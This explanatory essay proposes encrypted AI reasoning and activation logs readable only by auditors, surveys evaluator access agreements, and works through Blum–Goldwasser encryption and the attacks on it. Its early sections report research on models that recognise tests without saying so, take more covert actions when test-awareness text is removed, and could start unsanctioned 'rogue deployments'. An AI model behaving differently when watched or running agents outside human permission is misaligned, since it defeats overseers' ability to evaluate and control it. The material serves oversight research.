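# Encrypting AI reasoning and activation logs so that only auditors can read them, and who should hold the key

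## What is logged inside an AI system, and who wants to read it

A company that runs a large language model can log the working text the model writes before its answer and the numbers the network computes along the way. Users normally see neither. This material, the AI internals, is some of the best evidence of why a system acted as it did. It is also full of trade secrets and users' private information, so developers share little of it, and outsiders can read it only if developers choose to let them.

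Encryption can let a developer store logs without being able to read them. The developer's computers encrypt each log entry as they write it, using a key that can encrypt but not decrypt. Someone else holds the decryption key, so the developer cannot open the files it stores. An auditor (a person or body independent of the developer and entitled to examine the entries) can obtain their contents later, under conditions both sides agreed on beforehand. The cryptography this needs is more than forty years old. Most of the difficulty is in what goes into the log and who gets the decryption key.

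### Reasoning text and activations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Early chat models went more or less straight to the answer. Today's reasoning models first write out step-by-step text, called the chain of thought, and many developers show users only a summary of it. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks, writes its chain of thought between actions, so an investigator would look there for the reasons behind them. For example, if an agent is asked to make a program pass its tests, the program may pass and its code may look fine at a glance, even though the chain of thought contains a plan to detect the tests and return the values they expect.

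OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor, typically another language model, could predict facts about a model's behaviour, using 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In one kind of test, the researchers changed something in the model's surroundings and checked whether the monitor could work out why the behaviour had changed. Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. But in a test of sycophancy, the habit of bending answers to please the user, the chain of thought revealed very little about the model's behaviour.

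The architecture of current models gives a reason to expect the text to matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models (frontier models), reports in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best model at each company it examined could not carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down. Much of the work on hard tasks therefore has to pass through readable text. That text may not describe the work faithfully, and METR ran experiments on how misleading it can be.

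Activation logs record the numbers a neural network computes for each token, thousands in each layer, with each layer feeding the next. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers use probes, small classifiers that detect whether the network is representing a particular thing, such as that the conversation is a test. Newer tools turn activations into sentences. Activations let investigators see some of what the model computes but does not write, and that share may be growing. OpenAI's researchers expected larger models, which do more computation per token, to be harder to monitor through their text at a given level of capability, and their experiments broadly supported this.

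Activations take far more room to store than text, and they are harder to use. A probe works on the model it was built for, and building one requires running that model on chosen examples. An auditor who has never had access to the model, or to a tool made by someone who had, can do little with stored activations.

### Keys, trapdoors and escrow

Symmetric encryption, the older kind, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If a developer encrypts logs on its own servers this way, it can read every entry, because the server that writes the entries must hold the key. Public-key encryption uses two keys: a public key, which anyone may have and which can only encrypt, and a private key, which decrypts and stays with whoever created the pair. If an outsider creates the pair and gives the developer only the public key, the developer's servers can encrypt log entries but can't decrypt them afterward.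 This protects only the stored copy. The server has the unencrypted text in memory while it writes each entry, so the developer could still save a readable copy.

Publishing one key does not give away the other because the pair rests on a trapdoor, a piece of secret information that makes an otherwise infeasible calculation easy. The standard example is multiplying two primes. Anyone can work out that 89 × 97 = 8,633 and, with a little patience, recover the two primes from 8,633. When each prime has three hundred digits, multiplying them is still instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any useful time. The product can therefore serve as the public key, with the two primes as the trapdoor. Manuel Blum and Shafi Goldwasser built an encryption scheme on this in 1984.

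Key escrow means leaving a decryption key with someone other than the data's owner, for use under set conditions. A firm might leave the key to its backups with a law office so that the files can still be opened if the only employee who knows the password dies. In this familiar form, the owner also keeps a key. The arrangement described above for AI logs is stricter because the developer never has the private key. (Some developers already send customers encrypted blocks of reasoning text, but those developers keep the key.) In both cases, encryption restricts access to whoever holds a key, but the conditions for using it are only rules, and a key holder who breaks them can read everything. The key holder need not be the auditor, and there are good reasons to separate the two roles.

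### What the parties want

Auditors want evidence the developer did not select. Even an honest company that chooses which transcripts to hand over can leave out important ones because its staff did not recognize their importance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the company. Cotra concedes that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. METR, for example, published the methods of an investigation Cotra worked on but withheld the prompts and code.

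That argument fits poorly with an encrypted log. If only an auditor can open the log, the auditor no longer depends on the developer to choose what to show, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. If Cotra is right about what is missing, opening an entry is much less useful when nobody may publish its contents.

Developers worry about copying, because a rival with a large collection of a model's reasoning text can train its own model to imitate it (distillation). Activations also reveal the model's design, since the number of values in a layer is the network's width. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that analysts can infer such details even from the probabilities a model assigns to its next token alone. They add that an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry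 know-how from one to another.

Users also have an interest in who reads the logs, but no one represents them in that decision. The logs contain their prompts, and the chain of thought tends to restate details from them, such as the symptoms someone described or the contract a lawyer pasted in. Users gave the company this information to get an answer. Encrypting the logs under an outsider's key prevents the company's own staff from reading the stored copy, which is a real gain in privacy, but it also gives access to an outsider whom the users never chose.

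OpenAI's researchers say chains of thought are useful partly because training rewards the final answer and does not penalise the reasoning, which puts little pressure on a model to make its reasoning look innocent. If a developer started grading the reasoning for good behaviour, the reasoning would look better, but the developer could no longer tell what it meant. Milder pressures, such as length limits or a model's drift away from reasoning that tends to end in low scores, might have a similar effect. The reasoning did not become materially harder to monitor in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, but two runs are a small sample. METR's progress report records that the companies it examined said they had not intentionally trained reasoning to look legible, which is reassuring only to the extent that their word can be trusted.

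One reason to keep logs out of training altogether is that if old logs end up in the training data with the auditors' findings attached, the next model learns what auditors look for. A developer can't train on logs it can't open, but it can still grade the model's reasoning during training, before that reasoning is logged.

### Access by contract

Outsiders already read AI internals by agreement with developers. The broadest case so far is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what non-public information METR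 could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that no company had the right to approve. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

METR considered its freedom to publish a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, but it acknowledged several limits. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and the public would not have known. Companies could redact or anonymise whatever they liked, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between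 companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. METR takes no payment for these exercises, but it needs the companies to give it access.

Access to a model with its chain of thought switched on also differs from access to its logs. An evaluator with access to the model can run its own tests and read the resulting reasoning. The reasoning the model wrote earlier, while doing the company's own work, is in the company's records. To learn about this internal use, METR relied on what the participants told it and showed it.

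The second exercise went much deeper into one company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, explaining that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they were there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, did the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

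The publication terms also changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement, from Anthropic's internal report alone. That agreement let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. For the embedded team, Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and METR gained the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

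METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where it stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny adds that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR still disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it saw a private version of that report. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

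The second exercise gave METR a far better view and gave the public clearer notice of what it was not being shown. The developer still decided what to show and could change its mind partway. If an outsider held the key to the logs, the developer would lose one part of that discretion, because it could no longer read a record before deciding whether to share it. This would not help with publication, where most of the second exercise's problems arose.

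### How deep the access should go

METR's pilot agreements guaranteed access to chains of thought. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, thinks this is no longer enough. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, begins with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. When a model writes in its chain of thought that the situation looks like a test, a reader can discount the result. But a model may recognize a test without writing that down. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with probes and a tool for turning activations into words, it found awareness of the test in the text 0.8% of the time and unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. Using a later method, Anthropic measured unwritten awareness at 16%.

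Models also appear to act differently when they are aware of being tested. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo concludes that evaluators should get activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect this kind of awareness, and that outsiders should have the same forms of access that a company's own testers relied on.

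Apollo earns money from such evaluations, so it is an interested party, but the gap between 0.8% and 6.5% is Anthropic's own finding and is hard to explain away. A log that held only text would miss most of what Anthropic found there. The o3 result supports access to the live model, because researchers had to rewrite a model's reasoning and let the model continue, which nobody can do with a stored file. Much of what Apollo asks for also needs the live model, including fine-tuning (further training of the model) and steering (altering its activations as it runs). An encrypted log could meet the requests that only involve reading.

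The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out duties under the EU's AI Act, commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". Apollo notes that for a company's in-house evaluators, adequate access under the Code already includes chains of thought and, where appropriate, activations. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matched each to a standard mentioned in the Code, though this matching is their own interpretation and has no official force. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same levels and identifies which data belong to each.

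| Level | What the evaluator can examine (Hurel and colleagues) | Standard in the Code (Charnock and colleagues) | When it might suit (Charnock and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Final outputs and refusals, with basic documentation | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Raw chain of thought, selected activations, token probabilities | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
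| AL3 | All activations, the model's weights, its training data | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release that hangs on the result |

The two papers do not quite agree about chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators sometimes get them even with the shallowest access, while Hurel and colleagues put the raw text at AL2. A log with full activations would be AL3 in both papers.

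Hurel and colleagues wrote for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The taskforce drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. In response to calls for more access, they argue that each deeper level of access makes evaluation more rigorous but also increases security risk. They name seven kinds of risk: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence, with weapons use as a possible outcome. A stored log avoids some of these, because nobody can use an old file to tamper with a model or to copy its weights directly. Credential compromise still applies in full, because a private key is a credential, and a thief who gets it can read every entry encrypted with the matching public key.

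Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key it used for paid access to public models and run up a large bill. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it called both incidents near-misses. METR takes secrecy seriously, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models. Guarding one long-lived key to several companies' reasoning logs would be harder than any task described there.

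Charnock and colleagues are less worried. They think that technical, legal and physical safeguards already common in other industries can probably contain the risk. One technical safeguard they mention is the secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which an outsider can analyse data without taking it away. Enclaves still need all parties online at the same time. Much of the appeal of an encrypted log is that it avoids this requirement, since investigators often learn only after the event what they should have looked at.

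Evaluators are not the only people interested in keeping such records. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, backed by secure access for independent third parties. Its companion report on AI agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing their risks. An agent's actions leave traces in other people's systems, but its reasoning is lost unless the developer records it at the time, and in most cases nobody can yet say which outsider will need to read it, or why. The practical task is therefore to store AI internals as the model produces them, in a form that the developer can keep but only an agreed outsider can later read.

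## How Blum–Goldwasser encryption works, with a worked example

Blum–Goldwasser encryption scrambles a text by combining it with a long string of random-looking bits, produced by repeatedly squaring a number. Anyone with the public key can do the squaring, but only the key holder, who knows two secret primes, can reverse it to recover the text. Blum and Goldwasser presented the scheme at a conference in 1984 and published it in 1985 as *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*. No AI developer is known to encrypt its logs this way, and one that wanted to would do better with a newer cipher. The scheme is still a good model because a reader can work a complete example by hand and see what the developer needs, what the key holder needs and what can safely be public.

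### A stream of bits from repeated squaring

The bits come from a generator now called Blum Blum Shub, which Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub defined in *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (1986). It uses a number N, which is the product of two primes, and a starting number called the seed. The generator squares the seed, divides by N and keeps only the remainder (this is called working modulo N). It then does the same to that remainder, and repeats the step for as long as the user needs bits. Each remainder is a state of the generator, and it gives the bit 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even.

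In this example, N = 253 and the seed is 9. The first state is 9 × 9 = 81. The second is 236, the remainder when 81 × 81 = 6,561 is divided by 253. Repeating this step gives 36, 31 and 202. The first four states give the bits 1, 0, 0, 1.

Many simpler methods produce digits that look just as random, but Blum and colleagues showed that the digits from one such method can be predicted. The decimal expansion of 1/503, for example, runs for 502 digits before it repeats and contains every possible pair of digits. But anyone who sees the six digits 433399 from the middle can work out that they came from dividing by 503 and extend the sequence in both directions. A log masked with digits like these would be easy to break. Reasoning text often opens with stock phrases, so an attacker could guess the first few words, subtract them from the encrypted version to reveal part of the mask, and compute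 the rest. The squaring generator has to withstand this attack, and most of the mathematics below explains why people believe it does.

### Making the keys

The key holder first chooses two primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get N. In this example, p = 11, q = 23 and N = 253. The key holder sends N to the developer as the public key and keeps the primes as the private key. A real N would have at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 decimal digits.

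Both primes must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 because of how square roots work modulo N. A number that shares no factor with N is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the remainder of some square after division by N. The generator produces each state by squaring, so every state is a quadratic residue. Of the 220 numbers below 253 that share no factor with it, only 55 are quadratic residues, and each has four square roots. The roots of 202, for instance, are 31, 123, 130 and 222, because the square of each leaves 202 after division by 253. There are four because 202 has two square roots modulo 11 and two modulo 23, and each pairing of a root modulo 11 with a root modulo 23 gives a different root modulo 253.

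Someone running the generator backwards from 202 would have to know which of its four square roots to take. Blum and colleagues proved that when both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, exactly one of the four roots is a quadratic residue. This root is called the principal square root, and for 202 it is 31. Each state after the seed therefore has exactly one possible predecessor among the residues.

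Blum and Goldwasser's own paper requires primes that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. In the example, 23 meets this requirement but 11 does not. Textbook versions, including the University of Calgary's *The Blum-Goldwasser PKC*, require only a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

### Encrypting a log entry

Suppose the log entry is the four bits 1011. The developer's server picks a random number, here 3, and squares it to get the seed, 9. Squaring makes the seed a quadratic residue, which lets the key holder recover that exact seed later. The server then runs the generator and combines each masking bit with one bit of the entry using exclusive-or (XOR), storing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Applying the same mask again restores the original bits.

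| Step | Square of the previous state | New state | Masking bit | Log bit | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9² = 81 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 81² = 6,561 | 236 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 236² = 55,696 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 36² = 1,296 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 31² = 961 | 202 | – | – | – |

The server stores the pair (0010, 202), which is the masked entry and the final state. The fifth squaring supplies no masking bit. It lets the server store 202 instead of 31, the last state used for masking. Anyone who saw 31 could tell that it is odd and unmask the last bit of the entry.

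Using a fresh random seed for each entry makes the same text encrypt differently each time. If a scheme always encrypted a text the same way, anyone could test a guess by encrypting it with the public key and checking whether the result matched. Blum and Goldwasser stress that such schemes always leak something. The leak would be serious for AI logs, where thousands of entries might contain nearly the same short refusal. If a server used one seed for two entries, it would mask both with the same bits, and an eavesdropper could cancel the mask by combining the two ciphertexts.

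Encryption adds little to the size of a long entry. If N has k binary digits, an entry of l bits becomes l + k bits, because only the final state is added. The toy entry grows from 4 bits to 12, but the addition stays the same size for longer entries. With a 2,048-bit N, a chain of thought of 20,000 characters, stored at one byte each, grows from 20,000 bytes to 20,256. The earlier scheme by Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which first met the same standard of secrecy, replaced every bit with a number as long as N, so it would have turned the same text into about 41 million bytes.

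The example takes one masking bit from each state, as in the encryption method that Blum and colleagues sketched among the applications of their generator. Blum and Goldwasser take roughly the base-2 logarithm of k bits, which would be 11 bits per squaring for a 2,048-bit N. (Their bits come from a particular square root of each state, while in textbooks they come from the state itself.) *Blum-Goldwasser Probabilistic Encryption* (Hogan, Joyner and Nguyen, 2009), the documentation for a software implementation, works through a case with the primes 499 and 547, where each state supplies its last four bits. The seed is 159,201 and the first state is 180,539, which ends in 1011 in binary. That masks the first four bits of the text, 1001, as 0010. The 20-bit text needs five states, and a sixth squaring gives the final state, 139,680.

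Each squaring supplies only as many bits as the security proof covers. Blum and Goldwasser left open whether a much larger share of each number's bits would be just as hard to compute. If so, they noted, encryption could take as few as two multiplications.

### Decrypting it

The key holder reads 202 from the stored pair and needs the number from five squarings earlier. Finding it directly modulo 253 would be hard, but finding it modulo 11 and modulo 23 is easy, so the key holder works with each prime separately and then combines the results.

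For a prime p ≡ 3 (mod 4), the principal square root of a quadratic residue a modulo p is a^((p + 1)/4). The exponent is 3 for p = 11 and 6 for p = 23. Squaring this root gives a^((p + 1)/2), which equals a · a^((p − 1)/2). By Euler's criterion, a^((p − 1)/2) ≡ 1 (mod p) when a is a quadratic residue, so the square is congruent to a. The root is also a quadratic residue because it is a power of one.

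To find the state before 202, we work modulo 11 and 23 separately. Modulo 11, 202 leaves 4, and 4³ = 64 leaves 9. Modulo 23, 202 leaves 18, and 18⁶ leaves 8. The previous state must therefore leave 9 when divided by 11 and 8 when divided by 23. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number from 0 to 252 has both remainders. To find it, we use multiples of 11 and 23 that add up to 1, such as −22 and 23. The number 23 leaves 1 modulo 11 and 0 modulo 23, while −22 leaves 0 and 1. The previous state is therefore 9 × 23 + 8 × (−22) = 207 − 176 = 31.

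The key holder could repeat this five times, but raising to a single power gives the same result. Taking the root modulo 11 means raising to the third power, so doing it five times is the same as raising once to the power 3⁵ = 243. Powers modulo 11 repeat every time the exponent increases by 10, so 243 can be replaced by its remainder modulo 10, which is 3. Modulo 23, the exponent is 6⁵ = 7,776 and powers repeat every 22, so the exponent can be replaced by its remainder modulo 22, which is 10.

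- 202³ modulo 11 is 9.
- 202¹⁰ modulo 23 is 9.

The seed is 9, the only number below 253 that leaves a remainder of 9 in both cases. The key holder then squares repeatedly from 9, as the server did, to get 81, 236, 36 and 31, reads off the mask 1001, and combines it with the stored 0010 to recover 1011.

Blum and Goldwasser considered this jump one of their improvements, because earlier methods extracted a square root for every step. The exponents depend only on the primes and the entry's length, so a key holder who stores entries in fixed-size blocks can compute them once and reuse them.

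### Why an outsider cannot go back

Anyone who has N and the stored pair can square 202 to get the next state, 71, and continue from there, but this leads away from the states that made the mask. Because squaring only moves forward, a state from the middle of an entry reveals only the bits from that point on. Someone who learned the state 36 could square it to get 31 and read the last two bits of the entry, but not the first two.

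In an example this small, an attacker can recover the whole entry by repeated squaring. The states repeat in a cycle of 20, so fifteen more squarings starting from 202 lead to 9, which reveals the entry. Blum and colleagues devoted a good part of their paper to the length of these cycles. They recommend primes of a special form, in which p = 2p₁ + 1 and p₁ = 2p₂ + 1, with p₁ and p₂ also prime. With suitable primes of this kind, the cycle can contain about N/8 states. For a 2,048-bit N, that number has more than six hundred digits, so nobody could reach the seed by repeated squaring.

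The other way to work backwards is to take square roots modulo N without knowing the primes. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, proved that this is as hard as finding the primes. Suppose someone had a program that could find a square root of any residue modulo 253. Choose a number at random, say 123, square it to get 202, and give the program only the 202. All four square roots of 202 give the same input, so half the time the program will return 123 or 253 − 123 = 130, which doesn't help you find the primes. The other half of the time it will return 31 or 222. Suppose it returns 31. Both 123 and 31 have the same square modulo 253, so 253 must divide 123² − 31², which equals (123 − 31) × (123 + 31), or 92 × 154. But 253 divides neither 92 nor 154, so one of its primes must divide 92 and the other must divide 154. The greatest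 common divisor of 92 and 253 is therefore one of the primes, 23, and a computer can find greatest common divisors very quickly even for enormous numbers.

On average, two attempts are enough. Rabin also showed that a program that worked for only one residue in a thousand would still be enough to factor N, with a thousand times the computation. So if factoring N is infeasible, taking square roots modulo N must be infeasible for nearly every residue. RSA, which also relies on the product of two primes, had no such guarantee. Factoring the product breaks RSA, but Rabin pointed out that there might be a way to break it without factoring.

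### What the security proof covers

Rabin's theorem concerns finding a whole square root, but an attacker could benefit from much less, such as one masking bit in ten or a hint that a log entry contains a particular name. Blum and Goldwasser set out to rule out all such hints. Under their standard of secrecy, the attacker chooses a text, receives either an encryption of it or an encryption of random bits, and has to say which. The scheme is secure if no practical program can do this noticeably better than by guessing. A program that could extract any useful fact from encrypted entries could also pass this test, so if the scheme is secure, no practical program can extract such facts.

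The proof shows how to turn a successful attack into a factoring method. Suppose a program identifies a text as the chosen one 60% of the time when it is and 50% of the time when the text is random. We can build five versions of the four-bit entry 1011. The first is four random bits. The second keeps the last bit of 1011, the third keeps the last two, and the fourth keeps the last three, with the remaining bits random. The fifth is 1011 itself. The program's rate rises from 50% to 60% over these four steps, so at least one step must raise it by 2.5 percentage points or more.

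Suppose it is the step at which the second bit of the entry becomes genuine. The attacker takes a state, 36, and squares forwards to get 31 and 202. These three numbers give the masks for the third and fourth bits and the final state. The first bit is random, so its mask does not matter. The only missing mask is the one for the second bit, which is the last binary digit of the principal square root of 36 and shows whether that root is odd or even. The attacker runs the program with this mask set to 0 and then to 1, and compares the answers to get a guess at the digit that is right slightly more than half the time.

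Blum and colleagues showed that a program that could tell whether a principal root is odd or even could also be used to identify quadratic residues. The University of Calgary notes include the same argument. Suppose we want to know whether 222 is a quadratic residue modulo 253. Its square leaves a remainder of 202. The principal root of 202 must be either 222 or 253 − 222 = 31, because the Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute, rules out the other two roots. Since 253 is odd, one of the remaining candidates is even and the other is odd. If the program reports that the principal root is odd, it must be 31, so 222 is not a residue. Cryptographers already believed that it was hard to decide which numbers are residues without knowing the primes.

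That argument needed an extra assumption, though, because no one had shown that recognising residues is as hard as factoring. Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich removed the need for it in time for the encryption paper, by proving that a program that guesses the last digit of these roots even slightly better than chance can be turned into a factoring program. Shortly before their own paper was printed, Blum and colleagues added a note saying that they too now needed to assume only that factoring is hard.

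If a ciphertext leaked anything about its text, an attacker could use the leak to tell encrypted texts apart, then to guess one bit of a square root slightly better than chance, and then to find the primes. This is a much better guarantee than most ciphers had at the time, but it has limits that matter for logs.

The security proof holds "for sufficiently large k", so it does not establish how long N has to be. Each stage of the proof also reduces the attacker's advantage. Over an entry of 160,000 bits, an advantage of ten percentage points could shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of a point per step, and a factoring method built on so small an advantage would be very slow. At some key lengths, a real attack on long entries could therefore exist without providing a practical way to factor N. Nobody has found such an attack, but the proof by itself does not rule one out.

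The proof also assumes that all texts are the same length. In practice, a stored entry reveals the exact length of its text, and the length of a chain of thought gives some indication of how hard the question was for the model. A developer can hide the length by padding entries to a fixed size before encrypting them.

The proof covers only passive eavesdroppers, such as a thief with a copy of the developer's storage, who see N and the stored entries and can encrypt whatever they like. Blum and Goldwasser wrote that their scheme fails against a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker gets the key holder to decrypt made-up entries. This is a realistic risk for AI logs, because the developer writes the entries that the key holder will decrypt. *Practical Chosen Ciphertext Secure Encryption from Factoring* presents a later scheme, built on theirs, that resists the attack.

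### How well the assumption is holding up

The scheme's security depends on factoring being hard, and we believe it is hard because many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast method. RSA keys and factoring challenges also use products of two primes, so results on factoring those numbers apply directly to N.

In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored an 896-bit challenge number. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Two months later, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a more efficient way to factor 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure. Rumours in late November that RSA had been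 broken were false (Martin 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). On December 2 American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

None of this breaks a 2,048-bit N today. But the contents of the logs may remain harmful for ten or twenty years, so N has to resist factoring for that long. A thief can copy the stored pairs now and wait. Anyone who later factors N, with better methods or a quantum computer, can decrypt every entry the developer encrypted under it, because each entry is stored with its final state.

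### Who has what

In the logging arrangement the parts of the scheme fall to different parties.

| Part | In the example | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public key N | 253 | The developer, and anyone else who wants it |
| Primes p and q | 11 and 23 | The key holder only |
| Masked entry and final state | 0010 and 202 | Whoever stores the log; they can lie in the open |
| Seed and earlier states | 9; then 81, 236, 36 and 31 | The developer while encrypting, and the key holder when decrypting |
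| Log entry in plain form | 1011 | The developer while encrypting, and later the auditor |

The key holder has to choose the primes. If the developer generated the key pair and handed over the private key, it could keep a copy, and no one could detect this from N or the stored entries.

The scheme is weakest at the fourth row of the table. The developer cannot compute the seed, 9, from 202, but it chose the seed and had it in its server's memory. If it keeps the seed, it can regenerate the mask and read the entry at any time, without knowing the primes or breaking the encryption. The security proof does not cover this case because it assumes the attacker does not know the seed. The scheme prevents the developer from reading the entry only if the server erases the seed and the plain text as soon as it has stored the pair.

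Erasing the seed alone is not enough. Squaring the random number it came from, 3 in the example, gives the seed again. The first state, 81, decrypts the whole entry because the masking starts there, and any later state decrypts the rest of the entry from that point on. Most servers also draw their random numbers from a software generator, and a saved copy of the generator's internal state could let the developer work out every seed it produced afterwards. A careful design would erase all of these values, and an auditor would want some proof that it had, because the stored pair would be (0010, 202) whether or not the server kept the seed.

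## Why real logs need a different cipher

Blum–Goldwasser encryption, which dates from 1984, protects stored entries from someone who can only look at them. It is poorly suited to a real log, where auditors open entries that other people could have altered, servers write enormous numbers of entries, some entries may hold gigabytes of activations, and the contents may have to stay secret for decades. The ciphers that have replaced it still follow its basic design.

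### Decrypting for an attacker

An auditor who decrypts every log entry they receive is an easy target for a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which an attacker submits made-up entries and learns secrets from the results of decrypting them.

In the worked example, the server stored the text 1011 as the pair (0010, 202). Suppose a thief has copied that pair and slips a different one, (1111, 202), into the batch the auditor is about to open. Both pairs have the same final state, 202, so the auditor recovers the same seed and mask, 1001, and returns 0110, which is 1111 combined with the mask. The thief combines 0110 with the 1111 they submitted to get the mask, then combines the mask with the stolen 0010 to get the original text, 1011.

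The University of Calgary notes describe this attack with a random string in place of 1111. The decrypted text then looks like noise, so an auditor would probably take it for a damaged entry and might well send it back to the developer to ask what went wrong. The developer is best placed to try this because it has all the stored pairs, supplies the entries and may see the results. It could read its own log this way even if its servers had erased every seed.

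Releasing the seeds is worse, because one well-chosen request would then reveal the private key. An auditor might want to publish a recovered seed to prove honest decryption, since anyone could square it repeatedly, check that it leads to the stored final state and confirm the text. With N = 253, an attacker starts from 2 and squares five times, as the server would for a four-bit entry, to get 2³² modulo 253, which is 81. The attacker submits 81 as a final state with any four bits, and the auditor works back five steps and returns the seed 163. The greatest common divisor of 163 − 2 = 161 and 253 is 23, one of the two secret primes.

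This works because 2 and 163 both lead to 81, and the auditor's method always returns the one that is a quadratic residue. The number 2 is a residue modulo 23 but not modulo 11, so the method returns 163, which equals 2 modulo 23 and −2 modulo 11. The difference between 2 and 163 is therefore divisible by 23 but not by 11. An attacker can recognise suitable starting numbers from their Jacobi symbol, which anyone can compute without the primes, so one request is enough however long N is. The attack uses Rabin's trick, with the auditor in place of the square-root program.

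Keeping the seeds private does not fully protect the key. The last masking bit of an entry shows whether the principal square root of its final state is odd or even, so an auditor who returns only text still reveals this parity for any final state an attacker submits. By Chor and Goldreich's theorem, which also protects the log from eavesdroppers, guessing this parity slightly better than chance is enough to find the primes. The auditor's answers are always right, so anyone who can send the auditor enough requests can find them.

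Blum and Goldwasser offered a variant based on RSA, and nobody then knew how to use such requests to invert the RSA function. The variant would not protect the log, because it masks text in the same way and the altered pair still exposes the mask. The danger is also practical. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages protected by a widely used RSA standard just by sending altered versions to a server and noting which ones it rejected as badly formatted.

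Someone who can write to the storage can also alter log entries without asking the auditor for anything. Flipping the first stored bit, from 0010 to 1010, changes the decrypted text from 1011 to 0011. An attacker who knows or guesses a sentence in an entry can replace it with another of the same length, and the auditor cannot detect the change.

### Why every entry needs its own seed

Letting one generator run on from entry to entry would save drawing a new random number each time, but only the first entry would stay secret. The first entry in the example ends at 202, so the second would start from there. Its states would be 71, 234, 108 and 26, which give the mask 1000, and its final state would be 170. If the second text is 0110, the server stores (1110, 170). But 202 is stored unencrypted beside the first entry, so anyone can square it repeatedly to get the same four states and read the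 second text, then start from 170 to read the third.

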